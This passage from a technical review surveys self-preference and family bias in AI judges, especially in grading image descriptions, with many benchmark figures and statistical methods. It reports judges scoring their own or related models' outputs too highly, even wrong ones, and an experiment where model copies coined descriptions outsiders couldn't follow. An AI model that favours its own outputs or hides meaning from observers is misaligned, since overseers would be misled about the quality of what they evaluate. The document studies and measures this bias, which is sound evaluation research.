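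Evaluators can't always tell from public information whether two models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. They also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the models had different developers and architectures. As models improve, it may become harder to find a grader that doesn't share the tested model's mistakes.

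### Descriptions that work better between copies of a model

The best evidence for shared usage comes from a guessing game in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026). Two models saw the same ten pictures. One described a picture, and the other had to pick it out. In one version, the researchers told the describing model to invent a way of describing the pictures that an outside observer wouldn't understand. The guessing model sometimes received the resulting vocabulary and sometimes had to invent its own from the pictures.

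Pairs of the same model did best without a common vocabulary. Two copies of GPT-4o picked the right picture 71% of the time with flags and 60% with photographs, against 10% by chance. On average, they did about 30 points better than the best mixed pairs.

When the second model received the vocabulary, the differences narrowed and mixed pairs gained the most. With photographs, a Pixtral model describing pictures to a Qwen model reached 81%, compared with 72% for two copies of Pixtral. So the mixed pairs had failed earlier partly because the conventions were unfamiliar, not only because the models were weaker. Models also often understood the private descriptions better than people did.

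This shows that two copies of a model can understand each other's odd wording without agreeing on it first, but the researchers asked for obscure language, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary descriptions. When they asked GPT-4o for natural language, it invented words such as "Surfdog" if it could use only one word, but almost never did so with two or more. The experiment also compared copies of one model with unrelated models, so it gives little evidence about models that are only loosely related. Shared usage is probably a small problem in long, ordinary captions, and a larger one when training rewards a model for writing descriptions that the same model can understand.

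### Probable text and self-recognition

In 2024, researchers proposed two explanations for self-preference in language models that judge text. In April, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write summaries of news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were right more than 90% of the time.

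The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Models the researchers trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing vowel counts, showed the same relationship. The researchers took this as evidence that the relationship was not a side effect of training, but it could equally mean that something else drives both recognition and preference.

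They also told the models who had written each summary and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labeled as their own, even when the label was wrong. On the other dataset, swapping the labels made no clear difference. The researchers said that a correlation couldn't prove that recognition causes preference.

In October, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a simpler explanation that doesn't require recognition. They measured how familiar a text is to a model by its perplexity:

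perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to token i. More predictable text has lower perplexity.

"Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge" compared eight models' judgments with human preferences from 33,000 conversations. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest self-preference among the eight models.

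Most of the judges whose perplexities were available gave more weight to low perplexity than people did. This held whether or not the judge had written the text, which suggests that judges favor their own text because it is familiar. The explanation wasn't tested for GPT-4, which had the strongest bias, because its perplexities weren't available.

Work from 2026 supports both explanations in part. Awuni and colleagues found that the average log-probability per token was −0.69 when judges read text from their own family and −1.38 when they read text from other families. The family's own text was therefore about twice as probable per token, with a perplexity of roughly 2 instead of 4. Controlling for this familiarity reduced their estimate of family bias by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the scale of their statistical model. The remaining bias was still statistically significant. They caution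 that the reduction doesn't show that familiarity causes the bias, because familiar text might also have qualities that merit a higher score.

Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar perplexity. Among the quarter of coding answers with the lowest perplexity for the judges, the judges still passed their own failed answers 1.48 times as often as those of unrelated models. The ratio on medical conversations was 1.03. The coding result suggests that perplexity doesn't fully explain the judges' leniency toward their own answers, although those answers may still have had the lowest perplexity within that quarter.

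Self-recognition separated the coding answers more clearly. The ratio was 1.88 for answers that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own answers that it failed to identify. This fits the explanation of Panickssery and colleagues, but rating an answer highly could also make a judge more likely to identify it as its own.

All of this evidence concerns text and code. Koyama and colleagues suggest that the same preference extends to image captions, since a caption that was probable when a model wrote it stays probable when the same model grades it. With images, however, familiarity is harder to separate from perception. A judge that misidentifies the goat as an antelope will assign the word "antelope" a high probability because of that error, not because of a stylistic preference. An evaluator could help separate the two by calculating the caption's perplexity with and without the image.

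### When the related grader really does understand better

A related grader might recover more originals simply because it understands the descriptions better. An unrelated grader may struggle with an unusual but correct phrase or a long paragraph, and then its lower score is the misleading one. The formula for inflation excludes this possibility by giving both graders the same h. Without that assumption, the difference between their scores is

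difference = (1 − e) · (hᵣ − hᵤ) + e · (cᵣ − cᵤ)

The first part comes from understanding correct descriptions better, and the second from accepting wrong ones. The total difference doesn't show which part is responsible. The difference of 0.14 in the earlier example could also arise if c were 0.1 for both graders, and h were 0.9 for the related grader and 0.725 for the unrelated one. The scores would then be 0.74 and 0.60, and the related grader's score would be closer to the truth.

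To separate the two parts, an evaluator can have people label a sample of descriptions as right or wrong, then measure how often each grader recovers the original from each group. Any advantage the same-family grader has on the right descriptions supports the objection, while any advantage it has on the wrong ones is inflation. Pombal and colleagues did something similar by counting only answers that had failed a programmed check, since a grader should not pass a failed answer however well it understands it.

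Shared usage makes the sorting harder. "The cup on the left" is a good description for a model that takes "left" to mean the woman's left, but a bad one for most people. The evaluator has to decide who the descriptions are for. If they are for people, the success of a grader from the same family with that phrase belongs under c.

A grader that really does understand a related model's descriptions better can still make a comparison unfair. Suppose two subject models both get 20% of their descriptions wrong, and the grader is related to only one of them. With the values above, the related model would score 0.74 and the other 0.60.

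## What experiments on image descriptions have measured

Most of the evidence on how models grade image descriptions written by themselves or by related models comes from studies of direct judges. This is only indirect evidence about loops, because a grader that rates a description too highly may still fail to find the region or redraw the picture from it. The closest test of a true loop uses ACON, a dataset that Chung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Are Any-to-Any Models More Consistent Across Modality Transfers Than Specialists?* They paired six models that describe images with six that generate them, and four of the models served in both roles.

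### Twelve models that graded one another

The largest test of direct judges is Philautia-Eval, which Koyama and colleagues published in April 2026. They took 4,500 images from the captioning dataset nocaps and had 12 models each write a one-sentence caption for every image. Each model then rated all 54,000 captions from 0 to 100, once with human reference captions and once without, for a total of 1,296,000 scores. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ten open models with 4 to 28 billion parameters.

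Averaging the scores over the images gives a table with a row for each subject model and a column for each grader. The raw averages are hard to compare because the graders differ greatly in leniency. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average score of 0.819 and Molmo-7B-D gave 0.490. Some subjects also write better captions, which raises their scores from every grader.

Koyama and colleagues therefore standardize the table twice. If sᵢⱼ is the average score that grader j gives to subject i, the steps are

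zᵢⱼ = (sᵢⱼ − mean of grader j's scores) / standard deviation of grader j's scores

bᵢⱼ = (zᵢⱼ − mean of subject i's z values) / standard deviation of subject i's z values

Standardizing by grader gives all graders the same average and spread. Standardizing by subject then compares each grader's score for a subject with the average score from all 12 graders. A model's self-score is the value of b where it is both subject and grader. A positive self-score means the model rates its own captions higher, relative to other models' captions, than the average grader does.

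All 12 self-scores were positive, both with and without references. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, and independent of the others, the chance of all 12 being positive would be 1 in 4,096. The table gives the self-scores of 11 of the models. The twelfth, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 1.26 without references.

| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
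| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

These numbers measure inflation in standard deviations rather than rating points. If eleven graders agree exactly about a subject after the adjustment for leniency, and only the subject itself rates its captions higher, its self-score is √11, or about 3.32. The score is the same however much higher the subject rates them, because the formula divides by the size of the disagreement. With 12 graders, 3.32 is the highest possible score. InternVL2.5-8B's 3.02 is close to that maximum and means that its own rating accounts for about three quarters of the squared disagreement over its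 captions. The score doesn't show whether that disagreement was large enough to affect a ranking.

Because of the division, one grader's unusual scores can also hide another grader's bias. With references, LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL so low that its value was −3.25, the lowest in the table, which increased the spread of Qwen2.5-VL's row and made its self-score look small. When Koyama and colleagues left LLaVA-1.5 out, Qwen2.5-VL's self-score rose from 0.49 to 0.93. GPT-4o is a better example of low self-preference because, with references, it was the only model whose self-score was less than one standard deviation above its average value for all subjects.

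Reference captions don't reliably reduce self-preference, even though they give the grader something to check against. With references, four of the models in the table had clearly lower self-scores, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, Molmo and the two older LLaVA models had much higher ones.

In the individual examples that Koyama and colleagues print, models' high scores for their own captions seem to reflect shared errors more than favoritism. In the most extreme case, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 1.000 to its caption about beehives that weren't in the picture. DeepSeek-VL2 called a bow a blowgun and gave its caption 0.940, which was 0.121 above its average. LLaVA-1.5 mistook rice crispy balls for marshmallows and gave its caption 0.932, which was 0.141 above its average. In each case, most of the other graders scored the caption below their own averages. The simplest explanation is that each model misread the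 picture again when it graded the caption, but three selected examples can't show how much of the overall effect comes from misread pictures.

### Preferences within and between families

Four of the 12 models (Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision) have a Qwen language model as their backbone. These four gave one another 12 scores, of which nine were positive. A group of unrelated models should have slightly more negative than positive scores on average, because each row adds up to zero and the self-score is positive. Among the 495 possible groups of four models, the Qwen group had the second-largest number of positive scores. This is reasonable evidence of family bias, although a count of positive scores doesn't measure their size, and at least one group that wasn't chosen for its backbone had more.

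These four models use different vision encoders. Molmo uses CLIP, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision use versions of SigLIP, and Qwen2.5-VL has its own. The preference therefore can't come just from a shared encoder.

LLaVA-1.5 favored the models that developers later built with its parts and data. Without references, its score was 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision, compared with 1.26 for itself. Its grades therefore differed from those of the other graders at least as much for its successors' captions as for its own. Only preventing models from grading their own captions would not remove this bias.

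Family doesn't explain all the preferences, however. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favored each other, although they come from different companies and share no publicly known parts. With references, InternVL2.5-8B also favored LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision. Koyama and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 may have learned from overlapping data or similar standards, but they can't check this because OpenAI hasn't published its training data. They try to average out such preferences with an ensemble called Pomms instead of choosing graders by family.

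The formula compares each grader with the average of the 12 graders, not with human opinion. This probably makes the bias of the Qwen group look smaller than it is. When a Qwen-based model is the subject, four of its 12 graders belong to its family, and any favoritism among them raises that average. An error that all 12 graders share doesn't appear in the table. The captions were one sentence long, so the results may not apply to the long descriptions that loops usually test.

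### Graders from the same company can disagree

*Understanding AI Evaluation Patterns* (Abdoli, Cilibrasi and Al-Shikh, September 2025) provides some evidence on whether models from the same company grade alike. If they did, an evaluator could treat them as a single grader. NVIDIA's Describe Anything Model described 762 photographs, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 compared its descriptions with ones written by people. The graders worked from text, so they didn't need to interpret the photographs.

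Each grader wrote its own positive and negative questions from the human descriptions, in the style of DLC-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a further set. Abdoli and colleagues then used sentence embeddings to measure how similar the questions were:

| Questions compared | GPT models with each other | GPT models with Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.81–0.85 | 0.70–0.72 |
| Negative | 0.69–0.75 | 0.56–0.59 |
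| Combined | 0.78–0.85 | 0.67–0.68 |

The questions the GPT models asked resembled one another more than they resembled Gemini's in every comparison. The paper's conclusion contrasts 0.78–0.85 with 0.56–0.72, but one range is for combined questions and the other for separate ones. Gemini never graded a description, so the study can't show whether GPT models agree with one another more than with Gemini about quality. The similarity matters most for question loops, where two question writers from the same model family may leave out the same details.

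The scores of the three GPT models differed widely. Each also gave separate ratings for accuracy A, completeness C and unsupported content P, which Abdoli and colleagues combined as

score = 0.6 · A + 0.4 · C − P

with a minimum of 0. The average was 64.0% from GPT-4o-mini, 58.6% from GPT-4o and only 17.8% from GPT-5. GPT-4o-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 0.43 points because it gave nearly every description about 0.85 for accuracy, 0.70 for completeness and 0.15 for unsupported content. In one photograph, a stone lay between two footprints in a desert. NVIDIA's model described a piece of driftwood on a beach, and GPT-4o-mini gave the description its usual 0.64. GPT-4o gave it 0.52 and GPT-5 gave it 0. A grader that gives almost everything the same score can't rank subject models, whatever family it comes from.

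Some of the gap between the graders came from the format. When all three used Gemini's questions, their average scores were much closer, at 72.8% for GPT-4o-mini, 69.5% for GPT-4o and 64.8% for GPT-5. The order stayed the same, so GPT-5 was still the strictest, but by much less than in the separate ratings.

Abdoli and colleagues also report that GPT models are about twice as good at detecting errors as at confirming correct details. Their scoring rule explains this gap better than grader bias does. As in DLC-Bench, a description earns the full point on a negative question just by not mentioning the false detail. The 92% score that GPT-4o gave NVIDIA's model on negative questions mostly shows that the model avoided those particular errors.

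The study had only one subject model, and it wasn't from OpenAI or Google, so it can't measure self-preference or family bias. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders*, provide a small test that can. They compared captions from their own model, UAE, with captions from other models and asked four commercial judges which they preferred. The table shows how often each judge chose UAE:

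| Judge | Against GPT-4o's captions | Against Qwen2.5-VL-7B's captions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 | 47.4% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 99.0% |
| Grok-4 | 30.6% | 62.0% |
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 56.0% |

GPT-4o preferred UAE's captions to its own almost nine times out of ten, while o4-mini, also from OpenAI, preferred GPT-4o's captions nearly four times out of five. GPT-4o chose UAE at least 89% of the time against every opponent, so its choices aren't evidence of a bias against its own captions. It may have favored something common to all of UAE's captions, such as their length. These results show that a strong preference of another kind can completely hide self-preference in raw win rates, and that two models from one company can be poor substitutes for each other as graders.

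### ACON, a loop with every pairing

ACON tests pairs of models in a complete loop. Chung and colleagues wanted to know whether any-to-any models, which can both interpret and generate images, are more consistent than two separate specialists. They tested four any-to-any models (Chameleon, Emu3, Seed-X and VILA-U), and added LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL as describers and Flux and Stable Diffusion XL as generators. They paired each of the six describers with each of the six generators, which made 36 pairs, including four in which the same model did both jobs.

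The dataset has 1,000 images. Half are private photographs that the models can't have seen in training, and the other half come from COCO. People wrote ten yes-or-no questions about each image after comparing it with a picture that an AI system had generated from a human description. Five questions covered details on which the two pictures agreed, and five covered differences. These questions are harder than general questions about the image because they include the kinds of detail that image generators tend to get wrong.

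In the main test, a describer captioned the image, a generator redrew it from the caption, and PaliGemma 2 answered the questions about the redrawn picture. The score was the share of answers that matched the human answer key. PaliGemma 2 was not in any of the 36 describer-generator pairs, so an outside model answered the questions. Chung and colleagues also ran the loop from text to image to text, where Qwen2.5 answered the questions from the final description. Qwen2.5 is from the same family as Qwen2-VL, one of the describers.

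Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Chameleon's captions scored only 53.9% when Chameleon redrew the images, the lowest of its six results, and 59.0% when VILA-U did. VILA-U's captions scored highest with VILA-U as the generator, at 62.2%, but VILA-U was also the best generator for the captions of three other models. As Chung and colleagues point out, such scores combine how well two models work together with how good each is at its own task.

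Because the table contains every pairing, these effects can be separated. Chung and colleagues did not do this for their accuracy scores, so the following is a new calculation from their published figures. If a describer and a generator have no special fit, their score should be roughly

expected = describer's average + generator's average − overall average

Emu3's captions averaged 57.11% over the six generators, Emu3's drawings averaged 59.70% over the six describers, and the overall average was 58.86%. The expected score for Emu3 with itself is therefore 57.11 + 59.70 − 58.86 = 57.95%. The measured score was 58.62%, which is 0.67 points higher. The same subtraction for all 36 pairs gives this table, in percentage points, with the same-model pairs in bold:

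| Describer | Flux | SDXL | Chameleon | Emu3 | Seed-X | VILA-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2-VL | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Chameleon | −1.6 | 0.8 | **1.5** | −1.0 | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Emu3 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | **0.7** | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Seed-X | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | **0.4** | −0.8 |
| VILA-U | −0.2 | 1.1 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.7 | **0.4** |

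All four same-model pairs did better than expected. They also did so in the loop from text to image to text, by 2.9 points for Chameleon, 0.4 for Emu3, 1.8 for Seed-X and 1.1 for VILA-U. Chameleon has the largest margin in both directions, although its raw scores when paired with itself are among the lowest in the study.

The other pairs vary about as much, however, ranging from −1.6 to 1.1 in the table above and from −4.2 to 2.9 in the reverse direction. VILA-U's captions did 1.1 points better than expected with Stable Diffusion XL, although the two models have no obvious connection. Sampling error alone could explain the smaller values. Each score is based on 10,000 answers, so its standard error is about half a point even if the answers are independent, and ten questions about one picture are not fully independent. Two unrelated pairs in the original table also have exactly the same accuracy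 and the same F1 score, a second measure of correct answers. One of these pairs includes Chameleon, so a copying error there would change Chameleon's values.

The 50% floor causes a further problem. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets about half of them right, so two weak models can't pull the score down as far as the subtraction assumes. The expected score for Chameleon with itself is only 52.4%, barely above guessing. Since a loop needs both models to succeed, it makes more sense to multiply their results above 50% than to add them:

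expected − 50 = (describer's average − 50) · (generator's average − 50) / (overall average − 50)

The same-model pairs still do better than expected under this rule, but Chameleon's advantage in the main test almost disappears:

| Model | Image loop, adding | Image loop, multiplying | Text loop, adding | Text loop, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Emu3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
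| Seed-X | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| VILA-U | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Another check, which doesn't use expected scores, compares the 24 ways to match the four any-to-any describers with the four any-to-any generators so that each is used once. Matching every model with itself gives the highest average in both loops. In the image loop, that average is 59.1%, compared with 58.4% across all 24 matchings. In the text loop, it is 58.8%, compared with 57.4%. By chance, the same-model matching would rank first one time in 24 in each loop. The floor could produce this result in the image loop, because Chameleon is the weakest of the four at both jobs and Emu3 is the next weakest. The floor is a less likely explanation in the text loop, where Emu3 is the best generator but the second-weakest describer.

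These results suggest a same-model advantage of around one point, though too few models were tested to be sure. An advantage of that size can decide a close comparison. Seed-X's captions beat VILA-U's by 61.8% to 60.7% when Seed-X is the generator, but lose by 61.1% to 62.2% when VILA-U is. Of the four other generators, Seed-X's captions scored higher with Flux and Chameleon, and VILA-U's scored higher with Stable Diffusion XL and Emu3.

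Chung and colleagues found more signs of fit when they edited the description in the middle of the loop and checked whether the redrawn picture contained the change. Most of the any-to-any models did fairly well on this test when paired with themselves, except for Chameleon's image generation, but they often did better when paired with another model. The researchers think several edits per image reveal how two models' representations line up, while a single reconstruction tests only one point.

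ACON compares copies of one model with unrelated models, so it provides little evidence about models that are related but not identical. All four any-to-any models are from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Scores were between 54% and 63%, close enough to chance that an advantage would be hard to detect.

### Newer loops and what they leave out

More recent benchmarks for models that both read and draw pictures mostly omit the mixed pairs. Yan and colleagues have each model redraw 100 images from its own captions and compare the results with the originals. UAE scored 86.09 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-Image 85.95. In the benchmark from *UniCorn* (2026), a model draws a picture from each of 1,401 instructions and then answers questions about its own drawing. Neither design can separate how well a model reads and draws pictures from how well its two halves work together.

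Yan and colleagues also compared UAE's captions with those of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored 81.92. UAE's score was again 86.09, its score with its own generator. The comparison was therefore not a fair test of the captions, because it tested Qwen's with either a different generator or UAE's generator, which UAE's captioner had been trained to suit.

Tang and colleagues came closer to testing whether an image generator favors captioners from its own model family when they replaced Qwen-Image with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The scores of the two Qwen captioners rose by 0.85 and 1.20 points, about as much as those of InternVL (0.66) and LLaVA (1.22). Only BLIP, a much weaker captioner, gained clearly more. This small comparison therefore gives little sign that Qwen-Image favored the Qwen captioners.

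Other parts of the test also came from the Qwen family. Qwen3-VL 32B, the tested model that ranked first, wrote the questions. The researchers selected among them with an embedding model adapted from Qwen2-VL, and Qwen3-VL 8B answered them from the redrawn pictures. Writing the questions probably helped Qwen3-VL 32B, because a model probably asks about the things it notices and mentions the same things in its captions. Changing the generator or the judge can't remove this advantage, because the questions stay the same.

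Repeating the loop shows which errors build up. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) used a version of the telephone game. A system drew two concepts side by side, described its drawing, drew a new picture from the description, and so on for five rounds. In one example, a cow became a pig. The researchers tested systems from OpenAI, StepFun and Alibaba on 400 pairs of concepts, played each game three times, and counted how often both concepts were still in the description.

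The pairs that survived in one developer's system tended to survive in the others, with correlations of 0.51 between OpenAI and StepFun, 0.50 between StepFun and Alibaba, and 0.48 between OpenAI and Alibaba. In OpenAI's system, similarity between the two concepts explained almost none of the variation in survival rates. The correlation was 0.05 for similarity of meaning and −0.18 for similarity of appearance. Each survival rate came from only 15 descriptions, so random variation probably makes the measured agreement between developers lower than the true agreement.

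Every game used only one developer's system, so the experiment can't show whether a chain that mixed developers' systems would lose fewer concepts. But the correlations suggest that many errors would remain after a change of developer, perhaps because some combinations are hard for any current generator to draw.

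## Telling grader bias from better descriptions

A model that gives its own descriptions the highest scores may be biased, or its descriptions may really be the best. Raw scores can't settle this, even if every model grades every other. Suppose models A and B describe the same images and then grade both sets on a scale from 0 to 100, with these averages:

| Subject model | Graded by A | Graded by B |
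|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 66 |
| B | 70 | 64 |

Both graders put A's descriptions first, A by 10 points and B by only 2. A is also the more lenient grader, but if leniency raises all of a grader's scores equally, it doesn't affect these gaps. Let q be A's real lead, and let a and b be the points that each grader adds to its own descriptions. Then

q + a = 10

q − b = 2

Subtracting one line from the other gives a + b = 8, so at least one grader is biased. But two equations can't determine three unknowns, and very different explanations fit the same four scores:

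| A's real lead | A adds to its own | B adds to its own |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |

An independent measurement of A's real lead would separate grader bias from better descriptions. If people put A's descriptions 6 points ahead, each grader adds 4 points to its own descriptions.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the raw gap between a judge's average score for its own output and for other models' output ranged from +1.09 for Kimi K2.6 to −0.90 for a small Qwen3.6 model. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared under controlled conditions.

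### Comparing graders on the same answer

A partial solution is to hold the text fixed and change the grader. Awuni and colleagues show how much this matters in a panel of four model families. They first compared the support each judge gave its own family with the support it gave the others. By this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, at 0.160, and Yi not at all, at −0.004. But these scores correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers.

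When they instead compared each family's own judge with the other judges on the same answers, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 0.076. Qwen's earlier figure had been 0.084 higher because its answers were strong, and Yi's had been 0.080 lower because its answers were weak.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, made a similar comparison with much newer models. Eight models answered 620 questions from physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers with the names hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. Four of the judges show why win rates are a poor measure of bias:

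| Judge | How often it ranked its own answer above a competitor's | Positions higher than the other judges ranked it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.2% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

The Qwen judges usually ranked their own answers below other models' answers, but the other judges ranked them even lower. By contrast, the other judges gave Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so its own judge could raise them by only one position, and it did so almost every time. Ranks therefore can't show how strongly a judge favors answers that are already near the top.

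This comparison also works for image descriptions, since it needs only a grid of scores from several graders on the same texts. Its weakness is that it judges each grader against the others, as do the standardized self-scores of Koyama and colleagues. If most of the others misread a picture and the model's own grader reads it correctly, that grader looks biased. The following four methods use a standard from outside the grid or add a control.

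### Regression on human ratings

Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human ratings to account for quality. Their regression predicts the score that judge j gives to an answer:

score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ · S + γⱼ · [own] + λ · [family] + η + ε

S is the answer's human rating, δⱼ is the judge's leniency, and βⱼ measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings. The self-bias γⱼ applies only if the judge wrote the answer, and the family bias λ applies only if another model from the judge's family did. The remaining terms are a constant α, an adjustment η for the aspect of quality being scored, and random error ε.

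The paper illustrates self-bias with a simplified example in which β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If two answers both have a human rating of 0.5, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other model's answer 0.40.

For the real data, nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, mostly questions and requests for summaries. Three trained annotators rated each answer on six aspects, such as helpfulness and completeness, and the nine models judged the same answers. Self-bias was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and close to zero for the two older Claude models. The Claude and GPT judges also favored other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

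Llama 3 8B had a clearly negative self-bias, meaning it scored its own answers lower than their human ratings warranted. Most of this bias came from its faithfulness scores, which rate whether an answer sticks to the material it was given. Human raters saw almost no difference in faithfulness between the models, but the Llama judges gave low scores, especially to their own answers.

The biases were small, but they could change a ranking. Most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the self-bias was about as large as the 0.02 difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

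The main weakness is noise in the human ratings. All three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time, but most ratings were high, so much of this agreement could be chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.28. If half of the variation in the ratings is noise, the regression corrects for only about half of any real difference in quality. A judge whose own answers are really 0.04 better than the others would then appear to have a self-bias of about 0.02, which is as large as the effect in the paper.

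Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variation in the human ratings can inflate their estimates. When they replaced those ratings with scores from judges outside each family, they found a similar pattern. This is reassuring, although those judges may share some errors with the judge under test.

The regression needs little change for images. The score can come from a redraw, region or question loop, and S becomes a rating from people who have seen the image. γ would then include shared errors as well as favoritism, because people mark down wrong details that the grader accepts. This is useful to an evaluator who wants to know how far the score is off, whatever the cause. With long descriptions, though, tired raters may miss the same small mistakes as the grader.

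### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, replace the human raters with a panel of three language models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of them belongs to the families in the main test. The panel's majority verdict is the "gold judgment", and the measure of bias is the DBG score:

DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

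In one comparison of answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, the gold judgment gave Qwen a win rate of 54.5%. Qwen gave itself 52.3% and Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, so Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. Without the gold judgment, the difference between the two models' ratings would have made Qwen look biased toward its own answers.

Neither difference is very reliable, because the test had 500 prompts. If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of them, the standard error of the DBG score is about √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points.

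DBG scores are also hard to compare across pairs of models. Chen, Wang and colleagues assume that a judge chooses its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the real difference in quality, b is the bias, and σ is the same sigmoid function as in the reward model of Bahng and colleagues. With b = 0.4, two equally good answers (δ = 0) give a DBG score of about 10 points. If the judge's own answer is much better (δ = 3), the same bias gives only 1.5 points, because the judge would nearly always choose that answer even without bias.

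A weak judge can get a high DBG score without favoring itself. If it picks at random, its own answers win 50% of the time. If those answers deserve to win only 10% of the time, its DBG score is 40 points. This may explain why Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model in the study, scored 41.7.

The gold judgment is only an approximation. It agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons, although the win rates were close, at 66% and 63%. The panel is probably less reliable for images, because vision models from different developers often fail on the same pictures. If the panel shares the grader's mistake, subtracting its verdict hides the error. An evaluator should therefore have people check a sample of the panel's verdicts against the images.

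In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the answers of two models in a single style, and the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Much of its bias therefore seems to have depended on wording. This experiment is easier to adapt to image descriptions, where the same rewriting would work as long as it keeps every detail.

### Tasks with checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so no person or panel has to judge it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and programming tasks. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the analysis covered the comparisons in which exactly one answer was correct.

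The researchers calculated how often a judge's preference for its own answer was justified. They also calculated how often the judge preferred its own answer when that answer was wrong:

| Judge | Justified, mathematics | Chose own wrong answer, mathematics | Justified, knowledge | Chose own wrong answer, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.3% | 86.2% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 34.3% | 88.8% | 73.4% |
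| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.8% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 30.1% |

Most of the strong models' self-preference was justified, but they also often chose their own answers when those were wrong. Both can be true because strong models make few mistakes. Suppose a judge's answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 comparisons. If it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in 4 of the other 5, its self-preference is justified 96% of the time, even though it chose its own answer in 80% of the comparisons where that answer was wrong.

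The justified share depends heavily on the opponents. On the knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B's preference for itself was justified 92.7% of the time against a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but only 45.0% against GPT-4o. The 86.2% figure for its mathematics mistakes is also shaky. The model chose its own wrong answer every time against the five weaker opponents and about half the time against the other two, and the average weights all seven equally, however few mistakes each figure covers.

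Judges often did better when they wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B chose 56.9% of its own wrong answers without this step and 19.3% with it, but the share for Qwen2.5-32B fell only from 71.0% to 56.2%.

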